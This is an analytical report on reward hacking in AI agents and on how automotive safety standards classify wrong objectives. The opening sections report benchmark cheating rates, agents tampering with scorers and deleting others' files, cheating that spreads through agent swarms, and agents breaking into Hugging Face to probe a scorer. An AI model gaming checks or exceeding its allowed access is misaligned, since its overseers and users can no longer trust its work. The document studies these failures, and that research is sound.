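In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, across 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

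Gray Swan defines cheating fairly broadly. According to Faisal, the definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The user certainly didn't want this, but carelessness could explain it as easily as pursuit of a score. The cheating rates are therefore an upper limit on how often agents pursued unintended goals in these scenarios, and they can't be applied to everyday use, where opportunities to cheat may be rarer.

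An agent may also cheat because nobody made clear that it shouldn't. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. With the strictest of three prompts, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the cheating in this experiment, but not the cheating that continued under the strictest prompt, which was about as clear as anyone could make it.

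Kouremetis's results can also be used to estimate what a taxonomy based on failed runs would miss. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, so they honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. A researcher who followed Lu and colleagues' rule would have classified the 58.5% of runs that failed and ignored the 15.4% in which an agent cheated and passed.

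The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it examined in its cybersecurity tests. The models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked about it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used a language model to look for cheating in the records, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the results as lower bounds because the language model may have missed some cases.

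Cheating can also spread between agents that coordinate well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In Cemri and colleagues' terms, these agents coordinated well because they paid close attention to each other's input.

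### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI invited researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

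METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early press accounts had explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the solutions. The people who made the evaluation had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they put a great deal of effort into getting around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

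The agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks, so misunderstood instructions are an unlikely explanation. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with each agent simply maximising its own score. METR bases these findings on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. It relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts and says these readers were often unreliable, so its account of motives is well supported but could be wrong in places.

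The agents divided up the work, warned newcomers of mistakes and tried to avoid duplicate effort. A labeller using the 14 failure modes of Cemri and colleagues would therefore find little inter-agent misalignment, although the incident is among the clearest known cases of misalignment in the AI safety sense. The labels "task derailment" and "disobeying the task specification" would both fit, but neither would indicate that the agents were highly capable and were pursuing a passing score, a substitute goal like the points in the boat race.

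### Why issue trackers show so little of this

Oddly, a careful study of 385 faults in agent software has no category for cheating, even though agents readily cheat in tests. There are probably several reasons for this.

Reports of a model's misconduct may go to people who can't fix it. The maintainers of an agent framework can repair a faulty stopping rule, but they can't retrain another company's model. If somebody tells them that the model deleted a test, the sensible response is to close the issue without changing any code. Shah and colleagues kept only faults with evidence of a repair, and 61% of their sample came from frameworks, so a complaint about the model's conduct would have had little chance of being included.

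A successful cheat also looks like good work, since the tests pass and the user has no reason to complain. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that even researchers who are looking for reward hacking usually depend on human inspection or on language models as judges, and that both can be unreliable. His team therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Users of ordinary agents have no such check. The audits that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 0.3% of one set of records and 3.4% of the successful runs in another. These figures come from different models and methods, but the gap between them and 37.1% suggests that people who don't look hard will miss most cheating.

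Chance can also make an agent's faults hard to reproduce. Suppose an agent deletes the failing test in 5% of runs. A maintainer who tries the task ten times has a probability of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 of never seeing the deletion. The maintainer may well mark the report as irreproducible, and Shah and colleagues excluded such reports. A schema mismatch, by contrast, generally crashes the program every time the same data arrive.

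Some of the difference is probably real, too. A test gives the agent a score to obtain and often a loophole for obtaining it, while a request to tidy a folder includes neither. Difficulty may also matter, since models in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

There is evidence that issue trackers contain some of this behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, collected from GitHub issues and discussion forums. A language model labelled the reports and could give each one several labels. Overeagerness was the most common label, at 43.4%, and 17.2% of reports involved destructive actions. Reward hacking accounted for 217 reports (6.0%), and tampering with tests for 45 (1.2%). In an essay on the collection,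 the people who compiled it call all of these reports examples of reward hacking. They argue that training rewarded agents both for merely appearing to finish tasks and for bypassing users' safeguards to finish them. That may be right, but the reports alone can't establish the cause.

Nobody has verified these reports, and the people who collected them were searching for misbehaviour, so the collection doesn't show what share of all issues such reports make up. But it does show that some users notice unintended behaviour and report it publicly. The gap in the taxonomy of Shah and colleagues is therefore partly due to which repositories they chose and which reports they accepted.

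The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a separate channel in which AI companies would log cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. The log would include the cases that a maintainer closes as "not a bug".

### Faults around the model and faults in it

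Changing only the model or only the software around it can show which one causes a failure. Gray Swan in effect changes the model by testing 20 of them on the same scenarios, so the spread from 0.8% to 62.8% must come largely from the models and how their developers trained them.

Thaman used simple measures to close loopholes in the environment. The rate of exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. This suggests that the fault lay mostly in the environment and that a software engineer could have repaired it in the usual way.

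The two results are compatible because cheating requires both a loophole and a model inclined to use it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the inclination is a fault that can stay dormant until the environment offers an opportunity. The Hugging Face incident involved faults in both the evaluation and the models. The impossible tasks and the failed isolation were faults in the evaluation and its software, and could be reported as ordinary bugs. The agents' readiness to attack an outside company for a score was a fault in the models, and fixing those bugs would not have removed it.

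Some faults are hard to place in this division. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A taxonomist could classify this as a fault of the model, because it was so easily influenced, or of memory, because it carried the bad example forward. Shah and colleagues include "context and memory" as one of their four dimensions, but its 67 faults involve data that the program stored or read wrongly. Here the program would have stored everything correctly.

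Faults in an agent's loop and faults in its model's inclinations leave evidence in different places. Maintainers repair the loop in public, so researchers can read the changes years later. A model's inclinations come from training, and only its developer can alter them, usually without publishing what changed. For example, no repository of agent software would have contained the fix for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

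## ISO 26262 and ISO 21448: faults and insufficient specifications in road vehicles

The taxonomies described so far classify faults that somebody has already found and, in most cases, repaired. Carmakers need definitions earlier, because they have to argue that a vehicle is safe before they sell it. They have two standards for this from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A wrong objective is therefore more likely to fall under ISO 21448.

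### What ISO 26262 counts as a fault

The ISO 26262 vocabulary (ISO, 2018) defines a fault as an "abnormal condition" that can cause a system or one of its parts to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct value. A failure occurs when a fault ends an intended behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues define failure more broadly, so that a service can also fail by following a bad specification.

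There are two main kinds of fault. A random hardware fault occurs unpredictably, at a rate that engineers can estimate, as when a memory chip wears out. A systematic fault comes from how people designed or built the system. It causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design or the process behind it. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are systematic. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) cites growing complexity and software content as reasons for the increasing risks from both kinds.

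ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which ISO defines as a failure or unintended behaviour of a system "with respect to its design intent". Harm here means physical injury or damage to people's health.

Suppose the specification of an automatic braking system lists cars, motorcycles and pedestrians but not horses. The system meets a horse and doesn't brake. Every part is in its normal condition and the system still does everything its specification requires, so there is no fault for ISO 26262 to cover. The 2011 edition explicitly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when working normally (ISO, 2011), and a later part of the standard repeats the exclusion (ISO, 2018). According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, and it addresses faults that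 make the vehicle deviate from that functionality.

The term "design intent" is somewhat ambiguous. If it includes what the engineers wanted as well as what they wrote, ignoring a horse is unintended behaviour and ISO 26262 applies. But ISO 21448 would then cover much less, and ISO evidently intends the narrower reading.

### Machine learning under ISO 26262

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where machine learning makes the standard hard to apply. The most basic difficulty they describe is the lack of a complete specification. Under ISO 26262, engineers refine safety goals step by step into requirements, a design and code, and check each step against the one before. This only works if they have fully specified what each component should do. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising a pedestrian, so developers train a model on examples instead.

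The training set then takes the place of the specification, but it is necessarily incomplete. Training also doesn't verify the model, because the model will be "correct by construction" with respect to the training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO accept partial specifications for such components. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can filter out some false detections.

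Salay and colleagues also checked the software techniques that the standard lists. About 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units, such as a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes, do not apply to a trained model. The techniques that ISO highly recommends and that carry over without changes mostly belong to the lower of the standard's four risk levels. A single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands is even more of a problem, because it has no stable components for engineers to check separately. Salay and colleagues advise ISO not to encourage such designs.

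Some of the hazards they describe involve no malfunction. For example, a driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop watching the road and, over time, may lose the skill to take over. They recommend that ISO broaden its definition of a hazard to include harm from such interactions between people and vehicles.

Salay and colleagues' treatment of reinforcement learning is less convincing. They give two examples of rewards that go wrong. A car might break traffic laws to reach its destination faster, or a car penalized for driving too close to others might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. Both would be cases of reward hacking. They conclude that such hazards "can be traced to faults" and therefore fit within ISO 26262 as it stands.

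That is true if the designers intended a penalty for breaking the law and a programmer left it out. If nobody thought of traffic law, the reward function is exactly what its designers wanted, and it is hard to find an abnormal condition, as in the case of the horse. ISO 21448 was still under development in 2017, which may be why they tried to fit the problem into ISO 26262.

They also argue that faults in machine learning cause no new kind of failure, because such faults can only make incorrect outputs more frequent. But when a car speeds to save time, its output is correct according to its reward function, and calling it incorrect requires another standard.

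A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed all the software requirements in ISO 26262, focusing on supervised learning, where the objective is a loss function. Their list of training faults includes "inadequate representation of safety in the loss function", so a poorly chosen objective counts as a fault even if the code computes it correctly. They propose requiring developers to analyse how the loss represents safety. A developer who did this might notice, for instance, that a loss penalises a missed pedestrian no more than a missed traffic cone.

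Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard depends on having a specification. They weighted each method by how strongly ISO recommends it and averaged over the four risk levels:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

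Engineers with a specification can therefore test a neural network by almost all the usual methods, even if they can't see how it works. But many of those tests are unreliable if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

Treating a trained model as software creates another problem. ISO 26262 permits a very low failure rate in hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures. It makes no such allowance for software, since programmers can correct every error on known inputs, so each failure on a test set is serious. Trained models usually fail on some test cases, and further training may correct one mistake while introducing another.

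### The causal chain in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of "functional insufficiencies".

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its designers did not fully specify the distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as too short a sensor range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The standard covers insufficient specifications at both the vehicle and component levels, and at the component level it also covers performance insufficiencies.

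An insufficiency may have no effect for years because it needs a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that starts the hazardous reaction. In another of ISO's examples, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made this particular sign look like a vehicle. An insufficiency that has not yet been triggered resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault.

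The full chain runs as follows:

triggering condition + insufficiency → wrong output of a component → hazardous behaviour of the vehicle → hazardous event → harm

The component's output is wrong in the sense that it contributes to danger, either alone or together with the outputs of other components. Here the component reports a vehicle ahead that isn't there, and the car brakes hard. This causes no harm on an empty road, but if a lorry is close behind, the braking becomes a hazardous event because the hazard can now cause harm. The lorry driver may still stop in time, and harm follows only if nobody gains control of the situation.

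This chain can include the inattentive drivers whom Salay and colleagues described. A driver who falls asleep removes one chance of correcting the car's wrong behaviour without causing that behaviour. ISO 21448 calls this indirect misuse and covers it if it is reasonably foreseeable. Its definition of a hazard is also broader than the one in ISO 26262, since it replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

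A single wrong output rarely causes harm. If a camera system misses a stopped car in one frame and detects it in the next, the vehicle brakes a moment later and slightly harder. If the system misses the car for several seconds, the vehicle may hit it. Engineers therefore need to know how errors follow one another, which an overall error rate doesn't measure.

Engineers can at least compare each perception output with what was really on the road. They have no equivalent for the planner, which decides what the car does next, and can only compare its decisions with a driving policy that they consider good. If they have put a poor policy into the planner's objective, the planner will make the same bad decision each time the situation recurs, while still meeting the objective.

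### A planner that passes too close

Take a planner that compares possible manoeuvres and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort

Delay is in seconds, and discomfort is a score for how sharply the car brakes or turns. The engineers set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. It can swerve past with half a metre to spare, or brake gently and follow the cyclist for six seconds until the other lane is clear.

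| | Pass at 0.5 m | Brake and follow |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 | 6 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 1 |
| Cost with w₂ = 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Cost with w₂ = 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Cost with w₂ = 2 and a penalty for passing close | 26 | 8 |

With the engineers' weights, passing close gives a lower value of the cost function, so the car passes close. A neural network that was trained with this cost function and learned to minimise it would do the same.

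Doubling the weight on discomfort makes the car brake, but only if the wait is shorter than eight seconds. The formula does not include the cyclist, so the new weight protects cyclists only because swerving happens to be uncomfortable. The last row adds 20 points for each metre by which the gap falls short of 1.5 metres. This works much better, but the car will still pass too closely if the expected wait exceeds 24 seconds. To prevent that, the engineers would need a fixed rule that rejects any pass closer than 1.5 metres, however long the wait.

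If the vehicle's specification covers only journey time and comfort, the original planner has no fault under ISO 26262, since it computes its objective function correctly and the car does what its engineers specified, but it has an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448. The triggering condition is a slow cyclist ahead while the other lane is busy. The planner outputs a path that leaves half a metre between the car and the cyclist, and the hazardous behaviour is driving along it. The hazardous event occurs if, say, a pothole is in the cyclist's way. The cyclist swerves round it, and the car and cyclist collide if neither the cyclist nor anyone in the car reacts in time.

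The pothole affects only whether the planner's decision leads to harm, while the cyclist also affects the decision itself. Engineers assessing how severe a hazard is need to consider potholes, but those looking for its cause inside the planner can ignore them.

The same close pass could have other causes, and the two standards would classify them differently:

| Why the car passes too close | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
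|---|---|---|
| The specification does not mention clearance, and the weights are the ones the engineers chose | No fault | Insufficiency of specification |
| A programmer enters the two weights in the wrong order | Systematic fault | Outside its scope |
| A failing memory chip changes a weight | Random hardware fault | Outside its scope |
| The camera misjudges the gap in low sun | No fault | Performance insufficiency |
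| The specification demands 1.5 metres, but the cost formula leaves this out | Probably a systematic fault | Possibly an insufficient specification of the planner |

The exchanged weights correspond to the reversed sign (A). The original planner resembles the boat race (B) and the flattering chatbot (C) because it correctly pursues an objective that leaves out something people care about. ISO 21448 therefore covers a system that works as designed towards the wrong end, but only if the result is a danger on the road. Neither standard would cover a planner that only wasted its passengers' time.

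The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard by saying that they need different measures. This is sensible because a code review could find the exchanged weights, but is less likely to find a missing concern for cyclists if the specification omits it too.

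### Is a training objective a specification?

The planner was easy to classify because its specification contained no clearance requirement. The last row of the table is harder to classify because the engineers wrote down the right requirement but then chose an objective that omits it. Whether this is an insufficiency of specification depends on whether the objective counts as a specification.

There is a good case that a cost formula is part of the specification. In a note to the definition, ISO extends the term to requirements that engineers derive from the specification or from safety analyses, even though many organisations would not call these "the specification". Engineers derive a cost formula in this sense when they turn general wishes about driving into something a planner can use. ISO also allows a scenario description to include "goals and values", such as putting pedestrians'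 safety before avoiding monetary damage. The weights in a cost formula express priorities of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, likewise puts the goals of the intended functionality in the functional specification.

However, the note is about requirements, and developers rarely write an objective as a requirement. They often treat it as a technical choice, like the number of layers in the network, and change it when training goes badly. Salay and Czarnecki also treat it as technical. In their version of ISO 26262, the safety requirements for a trained component consist of a partial description of its behaviour and a set of requirements for the data. The loss function comes later, with the training procedure.

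If the objective is part of the implementation, the planner in the last row deviates from what the engineers specified, and the omission is a systematic fault under ISO 26262. If the objective is a specification for the planner, the omission is an insufficiency at component level under ISO 21448. Both readings are defensible, but the first seems slightly better because the car breaks a written requirement and an ordinary test of that requirement could reveal the omission. In a company with separate teams for the two standards, however, each team could easily leave the objective to the other.

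The 2019 document gave "insufficiency of the decision algorithm" as an example of a performance limitation, and badly chosen weights would also have fitted naturally there. The corresponding examples in the 2022 standard are limits on computation, sensor range and actuation (the car's ability to carry out a command). None of these describes a planner that has plenty of computing power but minimises the wrong cost function.

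The 2019 document has a short annex on training machine learning models, which does not mention a loss function or any other objective. It describes how developers collect data, have people label them, train the model and then verify it, first on the training data and then on a separate database. ISO recommends a systematic search for bias and other limitations in this process, and suggests checking the quality of the labels and the coverage and diversity of vehicles, drivers, routes and tests. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the present standard, has a longer discussion in Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", directly after guidance on specifying a driving policy. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, now covers AI in vehicles at length.

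The definition in ISO 21448, read generously, is broad enough to include a training objective, but it includes no instruction to review the objective. Engineers could easily do so by writing down what each term in the objective is for, which requirements it represents and which it leaves out. ISO could also clarify the point, since ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has been due for revision since October 2025, and in March 2026 ISO closed a round of comments on a working draft of the ISO 26262 vocabulary.

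Engineers may discover the problem without examining the objective. Under the SOTIF approach, they sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous, then try to shrink both hazardous groups through analysis and test driving. Somebody who sees the car squeeze past a cyclist can record a hazardous scenario without knowing about w₁ and w₂. This is an advantage over testing against the specification alone, but the test drives have to include a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic.

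### A planner that learned the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to classify. Suppose the engineers correct the objective by adding a very large penalty for passing within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, and train a neural network on it. In all the training scenes, cyclists ride along the right-hand kerb. The network learns to stay well away from that kerb, which avoids the penalty as reliably as staying away from cyclists. When the car then enters a street where cyclists ride on the left, it moves smoothly away from the empty right-hand kerb and towards them.

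This case is the road equivalent of the missed coin (D). The requirement, the penalty and the code are all correct, so a reviewer would find no ordinary programming fault. ISO 26262 might still apply, because the car breaks its specification and ISO states in the 2019 annex that machine learning training can introduce systematic faults. ISO 21448 fits more naturally, because its scope explicitly includes functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms and the cyclists on the left are a clear triggering condition.

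It is less clear which kind of insufficiency this is. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, but a model whose goal has misgeneralised is still capable of the intended task. This car can detect the cyclists and steer precisely. Most engineers would probably still call this a performance insufficiency, since the model does badly in a new situation. Insufficiency of specification is a better description if requirements for the training data count as part of the specification, as they do for Salay and Czarnecki, because nobody asked for scenes with cyclists on the left.

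Either label would lead engineers to add such scenes or keep the car out of such streets, and either measure would make it safer. But neither label distinguishes this car from one whose camera can't see cyclists on the left, and the two problems call for different further tests. If the camera is weak, engineers have reason to test other positions and lighting conditions. If the car learned the wrong goal, they have reason to look for other features that always accompanied cyclists in training.

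The 2019 annex comes close to describing the problem. ISO warns that a model may have learned "coincidental correlations" instead of the essential characteristics of its training data, and suggests verifying it on data that developers have collected and labelled separately. This helps only if the second dataset lacks the coincidence, so testing on more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have revealed the problem.

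Salay and Czarnecki propose a check better suited to the problem, in which developers analyse why a model passed a test as well as whether it passed. They reason that passing for the wrong reason is "a form of unintended functionality". The CoinRun agent passed for the wrong reason in training. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that the check requires a model people can interpret to some degree, which is difficult with neural networks. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin instead, but they knew which coincidence to break because they had created it.

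## ISO/PAS 8800: causes of error in vehicle AI

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave it unclear whether a training objective belongs to the specification or to the implementation. In December 2024 ISO published a third document that might have settled the question, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which deals only with AI. It adapts both earlier standards to components that contain a trained model, and adds a causal model of how such components go wrong. ISO can issue a PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, faster than a full International Standard.

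ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related electronic systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and it focuses mainly on machine learning. Unlike ISO 21448, it applies to an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. It doesn't cover hazard analysis, because engineers carry that out for the whole vehicle under the earlier standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO therefore assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. This means that engineers do much of the work of turning intentions into written objectives before they apply ISO/PAS 8800.

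ISO is now developing a full International Standard. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. In March it abandoned a proposal that would have kept the PAS format, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, and on 7 October it registered two parts of the new standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set out general requirements. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 document will remain current for some time. According to the project pages of DIN, the German standards institute, work began in June 2026 on two supporting reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

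### Three sources of risk

ISO names three sources of risk in AI components: random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies. ISO 26262 already covers random hardware faults, such as the failing memory chip, and systematic faults, such as the exchanged weights in the planner that passed too close to a cyclist.

An output insufficiency is an output that contributes to danger even though nothing has broken. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives as examples a missed object, a "ghost" object that isn't there, and a wrong prediction of where something will move. A planned path that leaves only half a metre between the car and a cyclist would also be an output insufficiency.

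The term "output insufficiency" describes what the component produces, and the reasons for it belong in the causal model. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian has an output insufficiency whether its training data contained too few pedestrians or its loss function barely penalised missing one.

### The causal model

The causal model is in clause 6.7, "Error concepts, fault models and causal models", which has sections on the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and classifying errors by their effect on safety. ISO sells the full text, and its free previews show only this clause's headings. The section on root cause classes is about a page long.

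A second-hand account comes from Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, slides for a webinar by a software vendor and a safety consultancy. According to them, a functional insufficiency in ISO/PAS 8800 is a systematic, safety-related error of a component with an AI model, and it has one of three causes. The last column applies these causes to the examples used so far:

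| Cause | Example in the slides | A wrong goal that might belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Strategy for collecting data | The missed coin (D), or cyclists who always ride on the right in training |
| Design | Optimisation of the model's parameters | A cost formula that leaves out a written requirement to keep 1.5 metres away |
| Requirements | None | A specification that covers journey time and comfort but not cyclists |

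ISO/PAS 8800 improves somewhat on the earlier standards. The planner with a written clearance requirement and the planner without one could previously fall under different standards, and so go to different teams. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both in one document and gives them different causes. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), which discusses systems of several learning agents, supports the last row. It treats a mismatch between the specification an agent learns from and the one its designer intended as an insufficient specification in the sense of ISO 21448.

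However, the word "systematic" in the definition makes functional insufficiencies hard to distinguish from ordinary systematic errors. A loss function is also hard to classify if nobody wrote down what it was supposed to represent.

The headings in the August 2024 draft give some idea of what ISO asks developers to consider. They include training measures such as hyperparameter tuning, "Verifying feature selection" and "Monitoring multiple scores", and an annex on performance metrics. Checking which features a model relies on could help with a misgeneralised goal, and monitoring several scores could help with a bad metric. No heading mentions a loss function, a reward or a training objective, though the text under "Hyperparameter tuning" could well discuss one. The section on deriving requirements is about supervised learning, so developers who train a planner by reinforcement learning probably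 get less help.

### From a stop sign to a safety argument

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in which a camera feeds a detector that finds traffic signs and a separate component decides what the vehicle does. At each stage the developers produce "work products", such as a list of requirements or a test report. These become evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposed basing such arguments on a causal model.

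Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then derive requirements for the detector. It must locate a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. This requirement could already introduce a wrong objective, because it counts frames, while the danger comes from missing signs. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector that sees 19 signs in every frame and never sees the twentieth scores 95%, the same as a detector that misses one frame in 20 at random. Mickle and Nelson give a requirement that handles this better: the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must be below one in a million per hour.

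The second requirement covers false alarms. Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but read literally, the sentence could allow false alarms in up to 99% of them. Either problem would be visible in one work product, the list of safety requirements, if somebody compared it with the original limit on missed signs.

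A third requirement is that the reported position be within 1.2 metres of the true one. Hawkins combines all three requirements into a single metric, mean average precision, with a target of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. The metric averages precision over all levels of recall, counting precision as zero at levels the detector never reaches. A report counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true outline of the sign closely enough.

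A detector that raises no false alarms but finds only 92% of signs would score 0.92, so it would meet the target but fail the requirement to find 95%. Hawkins recognizes that the three measures trade off against each other, and asks for a justification that the threshold satisfies all three requirements. That justification is the work product most likely to reveal a bad metric.

For position, however, safety requires that every error over the 1.2-metre limit makes the overlap too poor for the metric. Hawkins instead wants engineers to show the converse, that an overlap too poor for the metric also breaks the limit. If the vehicle estimated distance only from the size of the box, a box 5% too small in height and width would place a sign 80 metres away at about 84 metres, yet it could still overlap the true box by 90%.

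Hawkins requires an equal number of samples for each type of sign. This affects the objective as well as data quality, because training lowers the average loss over all examples, so the number of examples of each sign acts as a weight. With equal numbers, stop signs have no more influence than signs about wild animals. The dataset requirements record this choice, and a reviewer could ask whether it fits the safety requirements, which are all about stop signs.

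The data could also contain a coincidence like the one in CoinRun. The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, while the vehicle will drive in Britain. Hawkins removes signs that don't apply in Britain and checks that the cameras are comparable. The samples must also cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage, but this list doesn't include the side of the road. German traffic keeps right, so most signs for the driver stand on the right, and a detector could learn to favour that part of the image. ISO requires a safety analysis of the dataset, which might reveal this problem if someone thought to check for it.

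Hawkins starts with YOLO, a ready-made detector design, and weights that another team had trained for an autonomous truck. A development log records the type of model and the training techniques, each with a justification. Hawkins doesn't mention the loss function. The omission is understandable, because a ready-made detector usually comes with a loss, and developers may not think of it as a choice. But a badly chosen loss would be easiest to notice in the log, and recording it would take one more entry.

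The developers train many candidate models and pick the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. They have to consider how each mistake would affect the vehicle and record their reasons in the log, so at this step, at least, they have to state their priorities openly.

Finally, people who did not develop the model assemble a verification dataset of especially hard images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. The chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is good evidence of robustness, but it can't reveal that the metric itself is wrong. ISO also requires verification to give confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". That wording is broad enough to include a wrong goal, but the tests Hawkins describes measure performance in difficult conditions.

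A stop sign detector is also an easier case than a planner, whose decisions engineers can't simply compare with what was on the road.

### Torc's list of failures in training

Engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list in advance how each step of development could fail, why, and with what effect. They rate each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. If each rating runs from 1 to 10, a severe but fairly rare failure that is hard to detect might get 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A check that lowered the detection rating to 2 would reduce the number to 54.

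*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies this method to training. It is a company document written by staff of the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. It divides machine learning into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and describes 37 potential failures with possible remedies.

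None of the 37 causes of error is a badly chosen loss function. The causes listed for the training step include overfitting, "incorrect algorithm selection" and poor parameter configuration. The remedy for a wrong algorithm is automatic tuning of its settings, which would leave the algorithm in place. Another remedy is to watch the loss and accuracy during training, but this would not help if the loss function were wrong, because the loss would still fall as expected.

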